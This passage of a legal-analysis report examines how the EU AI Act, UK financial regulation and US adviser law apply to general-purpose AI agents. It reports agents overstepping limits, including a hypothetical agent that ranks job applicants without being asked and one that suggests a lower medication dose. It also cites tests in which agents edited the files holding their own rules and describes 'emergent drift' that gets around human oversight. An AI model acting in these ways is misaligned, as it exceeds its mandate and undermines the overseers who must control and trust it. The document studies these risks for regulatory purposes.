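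For example, a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter is high-risk, but a tool that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker or rewrites her CV to suit a particular job is not. The Commission's reason is that the candidate starts and controls the process, outside the employer's selection. A system that decides who qualifies for unemployment benefit is high-risk only if a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses it. Tools for judges can be high-risk, but tools that help the parties or their lawyers submit documents are not on the list.

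Suppose the woman uses her agent to apply for a loan. The lender's agent reads the same bank statements, evaluates her income and past repayments, and gives a loan officer a score. This is a listed use even though the loan officer can disagree with the score, and the exceptions do not apply because the scoring is a form of profiling. It would still be a listed use if a credit agency produced the score and sent it to the lender. Helping the woman complete the form is not a listed use, even if her agent runs on the same model as the lender's.

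The Commission excludes from the credit category scoring for premium credit cards and for leisure or travel loans, which it does not regard as essential services. It also excludes systems that only set prices and those that mainly detect fraud. A system that both assesses creditworthiness and sets the interest rate is high-risk.

The Act is less clear about help for borrowers than the draft suggests. The entries on benefits and courts specify who must be using the system, but the entry on credit does not. It covers any system intended to evaluate a person's creditworthiness, which, read literally, could include an agent that estimates the woman's own chances of getting a loan. The Commission avoids this by excluding tools that explain how particular answers might affect the likelihood of approval, if they play no part in the formal assessment. This exclusion would probably cover OpenAI's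 planned tool for estimating a user's chances before she applies for a credit card. OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exclusion if the card company began using the estimate.

### Personal uses that do fall within the list

Some ordinary requests, such as finding a plumber, come closer to Annex III than a lawsuit does. The annex's entry on employment also covers access to self-employment, and the European Commission gives the example of an online platform that ranks self-employed workers for consumers. The Commission considers the ranking system high-risk, with no exception available, because the ranking affects who gets work in future.

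A personal agent that searches the web and picks a plumber does much the same job as a platform that ranks plumbers. If millions of households used one agent, its preferences could affect a plumber's income as much as a platform's ranking would. A provider could reply that the agent serves one customer at a time and does not control a marketplace, and that the Commission distinguishes between evaluating an offer and evaluating the person who makes it. Under that distinction, an agent that compares two quotes by price would probably fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, while one that reads reviews and rules out a plumber as unreliable would be more likely to fall within it.

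The list also covers applications that ask people about their political views and recommend the closest party. An agent that did this for its user would be hard to distinguish from such an application. The Commission would exclude a general chatbot that had sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or offering only neutral information.

### The household task under the Act

The table below shows how the five steps in the household example would be classified under the draft. The right-hand column gives an institution's system in the same area for comparison.

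| Step | The woman's own agent | An institution's system |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank statements | Outside Annex III | Grouping a bank's customers for marketing: outside |
| Recommending an investment fund | Outside Annex III | Assessing whether a financial product suits a customer: outside |
| Applying for a loan and moving money | Outside Annex III | Scoring her for a consumer loan: high-risk |
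| Suggesting a lower dose | Outside Annex III; the product route may apply if the agent is a medical device | Deciding for a public authority whether she qualifies for care: high-risk |
| Drafting and filing a court claim | Outside Annex III | Drafting the judge's decision: high-risk |

An AI system that assessed her risk or set her premium when she took out the policy would be high-risk if the policy counts as health insurance, and the European Commission includes cover for accidents and sickness in that category. A system that decides whether her claim is valid would not be high-risk, because the draft excludes claims management. So the agent that files her claim and the insurer's system that may have rejected it could both fall outside the high-risk duties.

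Although the table classifies the uses in her task, the Act classifies the whole system. If the provider had marketed the agent for every use and excluded none, paragraph 12 could make it high-risk because of uses that have nothing to do with her, such as screening job applicants. A high-risk classification might not help her much, because the Commission says, in discussing credit scores, that the assessment of a system with several purposes should cover only the high-risk one. If it takes the same approach to agents, the provider might have to test how fairly the agent ranks applicants, but not what it says about medicine.

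The high-risk rules therefore mostly don't cover the agent for this task. Better enforcement would not change that, because the list of high-risk uses leaves out the individual's side of these transactions. There is a reasonable case for this choice, since the woman can ignore her agent's advice but not a lender's refusal. The case is weaker when the agent acts in her name, because she may learn about a loan application or court claim only after the agent has submitted it.

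### Transparency duties

The duties in Article 50 apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. A provider that intends an agent to interact with people must generally design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission confirms that the duties cover agents, as well as systems that generate content.

In the household example, these duties would matter mainly to the other people involved. The woman knows that she is using an agent, but an insurance clerk who receives its messages may not. The duties are the same whether the agent is writing about a loan, a prescription or a lawsuit, so they still work when it changes field. But a clerk who knows that a message came from an AI system still does not know whether it is accurate or whether the woman approved it.

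### Would every general assistant become high-risk?

The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the approach in paragraph 12 "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules, which could apply to both providers and deployers of chatbots and agentic systems. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional use.

The Act's wording gives this objection some support. Article 3(12) refers to the use that a provider has specified, and a provider that doesn't mention hiring has not obviously specified it. The EU legislature also chose a limited list of high-risk uses, and that list would do less to separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones if every capable assistant were high-risk by default.

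A provider should not be able to avoid the Act by being vague. If leaving the purpose unstated were always enough, a company selling a recruitment tool would have to comply, while a competitor selling an "agent for everything" would not. Providers can also stay outside the high-risk category by setting limits, and the draft describes what those limits should look like.

Paragraph 12 therefore seems justified for products whose providers advertise them as suitable for anything. It is harder to defend for a modest assistant whose provider did not think to list excluded uses. The Court of Justice might well distinguish roughly along these lines if a case reached it.

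### Can a provider write its way out?

The opposite objection is that paragraph 12 lets a provider avoid duties by drafting its documents carefully. A provider could remove recruitment from its examples and exclude it in every document without changing the agent, which would still rank job applicants for anyone who asked. An employer that used it this way might take on the provider's duties under Article 25, but the original provider would have avoided them.

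The European Commission partly anticipates this by rejecting bare exclusions and requiring consistent limits. But paragraph 12 requires providers only to describe their limits clearly, and does not require the agent to enforce them. The passage on elections is more demanding because it refers to safeguards, such as a chatbot that refuses to give voting advice.

The final guidelines could extend the election approach to the rest of Annex III. An authority could then test an exclusion by giving the agent ten CVs and asking it to choose the best candidate. If the agent chose one, the provider would have to explain why hiring was not one of the agent's purposes. The experiment by Bisconti and colleagues gives authorities reason not to assume that agents will recognise sensitive settings on their own.

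However, an agent that refuses to discuss job applications would also turn away job-seekers, whose use the Commission deliberately leaves off the list. To avoid this, the agent would have to work out whether it was helping a candidate or an employer, and some users would lie about it.

### Can anyone foresee the agent's steps?

Another objection, in line with CERNAI's criticism of traditional risk assessment, is that a provider cannot foresee what its agent will do between receiving a goal and completing it. Paragraph 12 refers to reasonably foreseeable uses, so it may appear to require predictions that no provider can make.

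This objection is weaker than it looks for classification, because a provider can decide whether its agent is high-risk without predicting each step. It can go through the published list of uses in Annex III and check whether its materials offer the agent for any of them and whether the agent can perform them. For example, the provider of a personal agent can easily find out whether it will rank job applicants, even though the provider cannot know that a particular woman's bank statements will lead the agent to her medical letters.

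The objection is much stronger for the duties that follow classification. A provider of a high-risk agent must assess risks from its intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The definition of misuse refers to human behaviour and interaction with other systems, which does not fit the woman's case well. She asked for help with her finances, which the provider offered, so she did not misuse the agent. The agent may have moved into medicine only to cut her spending, without any influence from another system.

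One could treat the agent's suggestion to lower doses as part of its intended use, on the grounds that a provider that intends an agent to reduce household spending is responsible for how it does so. This reading fits the purpose of risk assessment better than leaving the suggestion out, but it still requires the provider to know that the agent might make it. A provider could find out by running the test with the household folder on its own agent. The test would not reveal every possible step, but if the agent suggested lower doses in a fair number of trials, the provider could no longer call the suggestion unforeseeable.

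## Who answers under the AI Act when an agent's use changes after release?

Customers find new uses for an agent after its provider has tested and released it, and the agent may take steps that nobody planned. Article 25 of the AI Act transfers the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system that wasn't high-risk a high-risk purpose. The article applies well to a company that builds a recruiting tool on someone else's AI. How it applies to an employee who uses a general assistant to choose between job applicants is much less clear, and it barely fits an agent that makes the choice without being asked.

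### Model provider, system provider and deployer

The Act gives separate duties to the company that makes a general-purpose model, the company that builds a system with it, and the organisation that uses the system.

The model provider must supply technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the provider of a model that poses "systemic risk" must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, report incidents and keep it secure. These duties do not depend on how a customer uses the model.

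The system provider must classify its system and, if it is high-risk, put it through a conformity assessment, which checks before release that it meets the Act's requirements. A deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions for a high-risk system and monitor the risks, as Nugteren explains in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*.

One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI provides both the GPT-6 Astra model and the Dots that run on it. A start-up that built its own agent on OpenAI's model would be the agent's provider, and would have to account for the model's known limitations in its risk assessment. An employer that gave the agent to its staff would be a deployer.

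The woman in the household example has none of these roles. She neither makes nor sells the agent, and she is not a deployer because her use is personal. A court is unlikely to demand a conformity assessment from her when the Act exempts her from even the lighter duties of a deployer, although the phrase "other third-party" in Article 25 could literally include her if she asked her agent to rank plumbers. For a personal agent, the provider is usually the only party that could be held responsible.

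### How another company becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The companies may divide the duties differently by contract.
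- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and the system becomes high-risk as a result. This explicitly includes general-purpose systems.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

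*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives an example of a change of purpose. A company licenses a general-purpose system and writes software that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs. The system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not altered the model, but it has given the system a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, so it becomes the provider. It knows this before it screens any applicants and has time to carry out the required assessment.

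Schnurr also finds gaps in the arrangement. The Act does not seem to require the company to tell the original provider about the change, and a provider with many customers may have no other way to find out. It is unclear whether a written ban on high-risk uses is enough or whether the provider must also enforce it with technical safeguards. A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires component suppliers to assist the provider of a high-risk system and does not exempt suppliers that have banned such uses, so an original provider might escape one duty to help but still have the other.

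### An employee who filters job applications

Suppose a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff. An employee in human resources uploads 200 applications and asks the assistant to pick ten people to interview.

This is almost certainly a high-risk use, although merely removing duplicate applications or planning interviews may not be, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft. Schnurr describes a harder case, in which staff do the ranking themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills.

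It is less certain who the provider of this high-risk system is. DLA Piper argues that the user decides what a general-purpose assistant does and therefore defines its intended purpose. The user may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25. That user would normally be the employer, because the employee uses the assistant under the employer's authority.

Bisconti and colleagues conclude in the legal section of *Boiling the Frog* that the assistant's provider keeps its duties under the AI Act. They reason that the intended purpose of a general-purpose assistant includes every high-risk use that its provider has not consistently forbidden, and that an employee's involvement cannot change that purpose.

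DLA Piper's argument is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's materials, not by users' requests. But that definition alone doesn't determine who is responsible, because Article 25 expressly covers deployers that change the purpose of a general-purpose system. The legislature must have expected some deployers to take on the provider's duties.

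The same provision is a problem for Bisconti and colleagues' point about the employee, because it would have almost no effect if a user could never change a system's purpose. They rely on the Commission's remark about human involvement, but that remark concerns classification and does not identify the provider.

Their point about marketing is stronger. If the assistant's purpose already includes hiring, as paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines suggests for products sold for every use, the employer has not changed that purpose and remains a deployer. DLA Piper accepts that paragraph 12 may complicate matters for these providers. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 75* offers some further support. It sets out a procedure for national authorities that suspect a general-purpose system does not comply with the Act, if deployers can use that system directly for a high-risk purpose. The procedure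 would be much less useful if every such use made the deployer the provider.

A provider that should have classified its assistant as high-risk, but did not, could rely on the words "has not been classified as high-risk" to argue that the employer became the provider by using the assistant for hiring. A court should be reluctant to accept this argument, since doing so would reward the provider for its own mistake.

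Each interpretation therefore suits some products. The likely result depends on the limits the provider has set and on how the firm came to use the assistant:

| Provider's limits | What happens at the firm | Who probably has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| None: it offers the assistant for any task | An employee filters applications | The assistant's provider |
| It consistently excludes hiring | Managers adopt the assistant for hiring | The firm |
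| It consistently excludes hiring | One employee filters applications against company policy | Unclear |
| Any | The firm builds its own recruiting tool on the system | The firm |

Article 25 does not specify how much use amounts to a change of purpose. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, even though general-purpose systems are meant for many uses. With a high threshold, a firm could reject job applicants using a system that nobody had assessed for hiring. One workable rule would treat the firm as having changed the purpose once it knows that staff regularly use the assistant for hiring and lets them continue.

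A firm that became the provider would have to assess a system whose model it cannot inspect. The original provider would not have to hand over its documentation under the duty to cooperate if it had clearly excluded high-risk uses. Most firms could not realistically comply, and would do better to stop using the system for hiring or to buy a tool built for recruitment. The rule could still deter firms from using general assistants for hiring, but it would be difficult to enforce because rejected applicants see only the rejection and the original provider may not know what the firm's staff are doing.

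### When the agent makes the choice itself

Suppose instead that a manager gives an agent access to the applications mailbox and asks it to arrange next week's interviews. The agent finds 200 applications and ten free slots, so it ranks the applicants, though the manager didn't ask it to, and invites the top ten.

Article 25 applies when a person or organisation changes an AI system's intended purpose, and an agent is neither a person nor an organisation. Schnurr concludes that the provision is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

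One could argue that the firm changed the purpose by giving the agent a broad goal and access to the applications. This stretches the word "modify", because the manager did not decide on any ranking and may not know it happened. The argument is stronger if she discovers the ranking and keeps using the agent in the same way.

The provider is more likely to be responsible if it sells the agent for office work in general. Under paragraph 12, the agent's purpose could then have included hiring from the start, without anyone changing it. If the provider had consistently excluded hiring, ranking applicants would fall outside the stated purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises providers of general-purpose agents to support such exclusions with technical restrictions. If the agent ranked applicants unprompted, those restrictions were missing or ineffective, but the written exclusion might still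 keep the agent out of the high-risk category.

On a literal reading, then, perhaps nobody has the high-risk duties, because no person changed the purpose and the documented purpose is not high-risk. This would be a gap in the Act's coverage, which better enforcement could not close.

Data protection law assigns responsibility more firmly than the AI Act. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the Spanish data protection authority holds an organisation responsible for an agent's use of personal data if the organisation deploys the agent and determines the purposes and essential means of the processing, even when the agent acts autonomously. Article 25 of the AI Act has no similar rule attributing an agent's own steps to the organisation using it.

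The Commission could address the problem in guidance. Its list of planned documents, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. Neither had been published in June 2026, when Schnurr asked for both to cover purposes that emerge from an agent's behaviour.

### Updates and substantial modification

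Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose that the provider assessed. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment.

Schnurr illustrates this with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to consider existing employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together these changes are likely to count as a substantial modification. It is harder to say whether the retailer would substantially modify the original system by using it for all vacancies, retraining it on the latest year's applications, or lowering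 the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer version, which could change the system's accuracy considerably.

Who answers in these cases depends heavily on what the provider covered in its first assessment. If the provider has not classified a general-purpose agent as high-risk, there is no such assessment to compare a later change with.

A change to one system can also affect others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's tool to score the risk of surgery, and another vendor's alarm uses that score to set how closely each patient is monitored afterwards. If the first vendor recalibrates its tool under a plan it declared in advance, the alarm may work less well, although nobody has modified it. An agent that connected several companies' tools could cause the same kind of problem.

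### Behavioural drift

An agent's behaviour may also change without an update, as it accumulates memories and finds new ways to combine its tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes three kinds of change:

- Anticipated adaptation includes choosing from a documented set of tools. It is not a substantial modification if the provider tested, documented and assessed it beforehand.
- Continuous learning changes the model itself, for example when the agent trains on its users' conversations. It may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it.
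- Emergent drift occurs when the agent develops behaviour that its provider did not expect, such as working beyond its documented uses or getting around human oversight.

The paper argues that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on the EU market if its provider cannot trace its emergent drift, meaning how its behaviour has changed. A provider must be able to show that its agent still behaves within the assessed limits. If it cannot trace the changes, it cannot distinguish ordinary variation from a real departure, so it cannot show that the agent meets the AI Act's requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and monitoring after release.

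The paper presented this as the current legal position in April 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk duties, so the claim is better read as an argument about what providers will have to show from December 2027.

The paper also finds a mismatch with the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, a software change is substantial if it alters the product's function in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, if it changes or increases the danger, and if someone then supplies the modified product. This test suits a software update with a release date, but drift is gradual, and the same copy of an agent can drift without anyone supplying it again. Nugteren similarly criticises the Act's own definition for assuming that modifications are separate events.

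In tests of loss of control by Bisconti and colleagues, agents edited files containing the rules meant to constrain them. The researchers suggest that a system that rewrites its own operating limits may have undergone a substantial modification. An authority could at least inspect the altered file and establish when it changed. But a simulated user requested these edits, so in a real company the user might be the one who made the modification.

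The best reply to the argument about drift starts from Article 43(4), which Schnurr discusses. A high-risk system may keep learning after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. So a provider does not have to predict every action, but could limit the agent's tools, memory and permissions, assess how the agent behaves within those limits, and check that it stays there. Schnurr also suggests that the AI Office could consider periodic reassessments to catch many small updates that together amount to a substantial modification.

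This reply shows that an agent can adapt and still comply, but it does not cover an agent whose drift nobody can trace. *AI Agents Under EU Law* itself recommends regular snapshots of the agent's tools and memory, along with monitoring that triggers a reassessment when behaviour shifts too far. The remaining disagreement is about whether such methods work. According to the paper, they probably do not yet work for systems of several agents, because researchers have published no adequate way to evaluate them. A provider could also define the limits so broadly, for example as "any office task", that the agent could hardly exceed them.

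Tracing drift might not reveal that an agent has moved into a different field. If a provider has documented that its agent can use both a bank account and a mailbox, the agent could go from handling bank statements to handling medical letters on its first day and might still be working as the provider assessed.

### Who supervises the agent

The Commission's AI Office now supervises many of the best-known agents. The original Article 75 let the Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its general-purpose model (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*). The Digital Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to cases where the system and model come from different companies in the same group. It also gave the Office exclusive power over AI in very large online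 platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

There are exceptions for AI related to products covered by EU safety law, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. National authorities supervise these, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

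In most areas, the AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI as the provider of Dots. A national market surveillance authority would supervise an employer that used Dots, unless the employer belonged to OpenAI's group. A national authority would also generally supervise a start-up whose agent ran on another company's model.

In the job-filtering case, who supervises the assistant depends on who counts as its provider, which is disputed. If the assistant's maker also developed the model and keeps the provider's duties, it answers to the AI Office. If the employer becomes the provider, Article 75 is unclear, because it assigns supervision according to who developed the model and the system, and the employer developed neither. A national authority would be more practical, since the AI Office is poorly placed to inspect individual companies' personnel departments.

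Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the division of powers between the AI Office and national authorities, arguing that agents make it harder to establish who has jurisdiction and may delay intervention. They also describe a "many hands" problem, in which several companies share responsibility for an agent, and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve it. They doubt that governments have enough money or technical expertise for the work. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges delays in setting up the national arrangements.

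The 2026 amendment addresses part of this criticism. When one company makes both the model and a high-risk agent, it reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which must pass the information to a national authority. The amendment helps less when different companies make them because, as Nugteren points out, the model provider reports to the AI Office and the system provider to a national authority, and each can report only what appears in its own logs.

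Even with complete logs, investigators may not be able to identify the cause of a failure when several agents work together. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time, and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Current models may do better, but they would still need records from every company involved.

If a national authority suspects that a provider supervised by the AI Office has breached the Act, it can ask the Office to investigate. The request must name the provider, describe the facts and give well-founded reasons for the suspicion. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. An employer using an agent to hire could fill many vacancies in that time.

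## When does an agent's action count as regulated financial business?

Whether financial law applies depends mostly on what someone did rather than what a provider intended, so it can cover an action that nobody planned. In the UK, a company probably needs authorisation if its agent recommends a particular fund, introduces the user to a lender or instructs the user's bank to make a payment. US law treats fund recommendations similarly, but has no single federal licence for arranging loans or payments. Under both systems, the company should have its licence before the agent acts, but a general-purpose agent may not choose the action until the middle of a task.

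### The UK perimeter

The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not. It rests on section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, known as the general prohibition, which bars anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the UK unless they are authorised or exempt. Breaching the prohibition is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The customer can usually also withdraw from the resulting agreement and recover their money.

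Sheldon Mills led a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board. As Mills (2026) explains in *The Mills Review*, a firm comes inside the perimeter if it engages in a specified activity, in relation to a specified product, "by way of business". The Treasury defines the perimeter, and the FCA can only recommend changes to it. The activities that matter most for a personal AI agent are these:

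- **Advising on investments** means advising someone on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, such as a named fund.
- **Arranging** means making arrangements for someone else to buy or sell an investment, for example by preparing and submitting her order.
- **Managing investments** means using discretion over someone's portfolio. An agent with standing permission to switch her funds would come close to this.
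- **Credit broking** includes introducing a borrower to a lender and some of the work that leads up to a loan.
- **Payment services** include collecting information from a customer's online payment accounts and instructing her bank to pay at her request. Separate regulations govern these services and contain their own ban on unauthorised business.

Another rule covers financial promotions. An unauthorised business generally may not invite or induce people to invest or borrow unless an authorised firm has approved the message.

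### Where information becomes advice

In the opinion article *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*, Davies (2026) gives the example of an AI system that explains an ISA, a tax-free savings account. This is information, but Davies is concerned about how quickly such a system can go on to influence a decision, recommend an action and carry it out. According to Mills, a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances is regulated advice, whereas guidance provides information or narrows the options.

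The test for regulated investment advice is stricter for companies without authorisation. Since 2018 an authorised firm has generally given regulated advice only when it makes a personal recommendation. For anyone else, advice on the merits of a particular investment can be regulated even if it takes no account of the customer's circumstances. An unauthorised AI company therefore can't defend its agent's praise for a named fund by saying that the agent would have told everybody the same thing. The company faces less risk if the agent says only that shares have tended to grow faster than cash over long periods, because that doesn't concern a particular investment.

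Mills describes general-purpose models as able to give highly personalised recommendations from outside the regulatory perimeter, but some of those recommendations may already be inside it. If an agent reads a woman's bank statements and tells her to buy a named fund, that is easy to classify as investment advice. It is unclear whether the company that sells the agent gives this advice by way of business when it charges only a general subscription. Mills asks the FCA to examine the "by way of business" test. It would be odd for the test to cover a firm that advises a few hundred clients for a fee but not one that advises millions of subscribers.

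An overseas supplier may have another defence, since UK law exempts some investment activities by companies with no permanent place of business in the country. The exemption does not cover every activity on the list, and its drafters were not thinking of AI assistants offered worldwide.

### The FCA's statement of November 2026

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. It followed a joint statement by the UK's digital regulators on personal agents and came eight days before OpenAI opened Dots to British subscribers.

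The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has warned technology companies that describing themselves as technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation, because Parliament sets the boundary of regulation (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). The FCA is already talking to companies that plan to offer personal AI agents in the UK. It expects some of their products to need authorisation at launch and others later, as they evolve.

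*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Suppliers should assess what their agents actually do. Activities that may require authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. The FCA acknowledges that it can be complex to determine whether an agent's activity is regulated, especially where a language model draws on personalised context.

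Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that an application that at first only presents financial information could later gain functions that bring it inside the regulatory perimeter, so its supplier would have to repeat the assessment. Reassessing when functions are added works for a budgeting app that gains a "switch now" button, but less well for a general-purpose agent, which may enter the perimeter without gaining any function. For example, after a user connects a bank account or the agent comes across a lender's website, the same browser that booked a restaurant yesterday could submit a loan application today.

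The FCA also expects AI suppliers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information, and to back them with operational safeguards. The safeguards go beyond paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which a consistent description of limits is enough. In the UK, a disclaimer alone should not determine whether an agent's action is regulated, because an agent that writes "this is not financial advice" above an instruction to buy a named fund has still given the instruction.

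In separate guidance, the FCA tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or let an agent work within preset limits, Business Quarter reports. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports a similar emphasis on clear limits. Such controls work best when the agent makes the transactions itself. A £500 cap would stop an agent from moving a woman's savings, but not from persuading her to move them herself.

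### What authorised firms owe their customers

A bank or adviser that uses AI is in a clearer position than an AI company, because it already holds a licence and has the duties that come with it. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives.

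Named senior managers are accountable for the parts of the business they run, whether the firm built its AI system or bought it. They must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Albu reports that the FCA expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and what controls would work in real time and under stress. CMS's *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services* raises the related practical question of whether the firm can suspend an agent without disrupting its regulated services.

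Mills finds that these duties work well when AI helps a person decide, but less well when it acts continuously within agreed limits. A customer may not understand the thousands of small decisions an agent makes over several months. Mills warns that one-off consent may not be enough for those decisions, and that customers may lose out before they notice. He still advises against replacing the framework, and no firm that responded to his review wanted to change the rules on senior managers' accountability.

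The Consumer Duty applies to authorised firms, so an unauthorised supplier of a general-purpose agent does not owe it, even when the agent gives a similar recommendation. Mills reports that around 26% of UK consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few of them realise that the formal routes to redress will not apply. Regulated firms complain that they are not allowed to offer such personal help without meeting the full requirements for advice. Under these rules, a customer can therefore get more help from an AI assistant than from her bank, but with less protection.

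### When a customer's agent contacts the bank

Firms also have to deal with agents they did not choose. Albu lists what the FCA wants them to work out:

- how to establish that they are dealing with an agent
- what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do
- how she can get support if something goes wrong
- whether to accept payments that an agent orders, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls
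- what liabilities they would take on by accepting

An agent that signs in to a bank's website with the customer's own password can look exactly like the customer, and the bank then has no reason to ask about anything else on the list. UK payment rules normally require two independent proofs of identity. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that these checks were meant for payments that a human starts, and are not well suited to an agent that makes many transactions for a consumer. They can show that the customer gave the agent access without showing that she wanted a particular transfer.

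Mills proposes that the FCA work on a "trusted agent protocol". Each agent would have a verifiable link to a customer, who would give it a limited mandate that she could revoke. A bank could then refuse an instruction that fell outside the mandate.

An authorised firm has another reason to check who supplies an agent as well as what the agent is allowed to do. Under section 27 of the 2000 Act, a customer may be able to escape an agreement with an authorised firm if she entered it because of something an unauthorised business said or did while breaking the general prohibition. In *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions* (2021), the Court of Appeal applied this to a pension that a man had taken out after an unauthorised introducer advised him to. The pension company was authorised but still had to unwind the agreement. If a general-purpose agent's supplier needed authorisation and lacked it,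 a fund company that accepted orders from the agent could face the same claim.

### Investment advice in the United States

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 also uses an activity trigger. An investment adviser is someone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Shares and investment funds are securities, but an ordinary savings account is not. Advisers must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state unless an exemption applies, and they owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must act in the client's best interest.

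The SEC's staff have read "compensation" since 1987 to include any economic benefit, so a supplier could not safely argue that its monthly subscription pays only for the agent's other services. The staff also consider anyone who gives specific investment advice more than rarely to be in the business of giving it, even as a sideline.

The publisher's exclusion might seem to be an AI company's best defence. The Act does not treat the publisher of a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation" as an adviser. The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration after several criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's funds, and it sued when he kept publishing investment newsletters. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because his newsletters offered impersonal commentary to the public and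 he had no personal relationship with subscribers. The newsletters came out less often than advertised, but the Court still counted them as regular because nothing suggested that he timed them to particular market events.

This exclusion would arguably cover a chatbot that publishes the same market summary for everyone each morning, but it would not cover an agent that bases its advice on someone's bank statements, because that advice is personal. UK law has a comparable exclusion for newspapers and periodicals, which would be an equally poor fit for a personal agent.

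A supplier could still argue that the First Amendment protects its agent's output as speech. Three justices in *Lowe* would have decided the case on that ground. But they distinguished publishers from professionals, who exercise judgement for a particular client whose circumstances they know, and accepted that government may license professionals. An agent that bases its recommendation on a user's income and debts is more like a professional.

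US regulators have said more about how licensed firms should use agents than about when an agent's supplier needs a licence. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, discussed agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond the user's intended authority, that their many steps can be hard to audit, and that general-purpose agents may lack the specialist knowledge for complex industry tasks. It suggested that firms monitor what agents can access, log their actions, restrict their behaviour and decide where a person must intervene.

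In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposed rule that would have made brokers and advisers deal with conflicts of interest in their predictive technology, such as a program that steers customers towards products that earn the firm more. Its examination priorities for the 2026 fiscal year include checking whether firms describe their AI accurately and supervise it adequately. Both concern firms that are already registered, whereas the FCA's statement also addressed technology companies that may not know they need permission.

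### Steps 1 to 3 of the household task

The table applies both systems to the woman's request for help with her finances. In this example, the company that supplies the agent charges a subscription and has no financial licence.

| What the agent does | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts statements that she uploads | Outside the perimeter | No federal licence |
| Collects and sorts statements from her online accounts | Probably an account information service, which needs registration or authorisation | No federal licence, though rules on data security may apply |
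| Explains how investment funds work | Information, outside the perimeter | Not investment advice |
| Recommends a named fund | Advising on investments, if the supplier does it by way of business | Probably investment advice, without the publisher's exclusion |
| Applies for a loan | Credit broking, if the supplier makes the introduction | Depends on state law; federal licensing rules mainly concern mortgages |
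| Moves money between her accounts | Probably payment initiation | Usually no money transmission licence if the supplier never holds the money |

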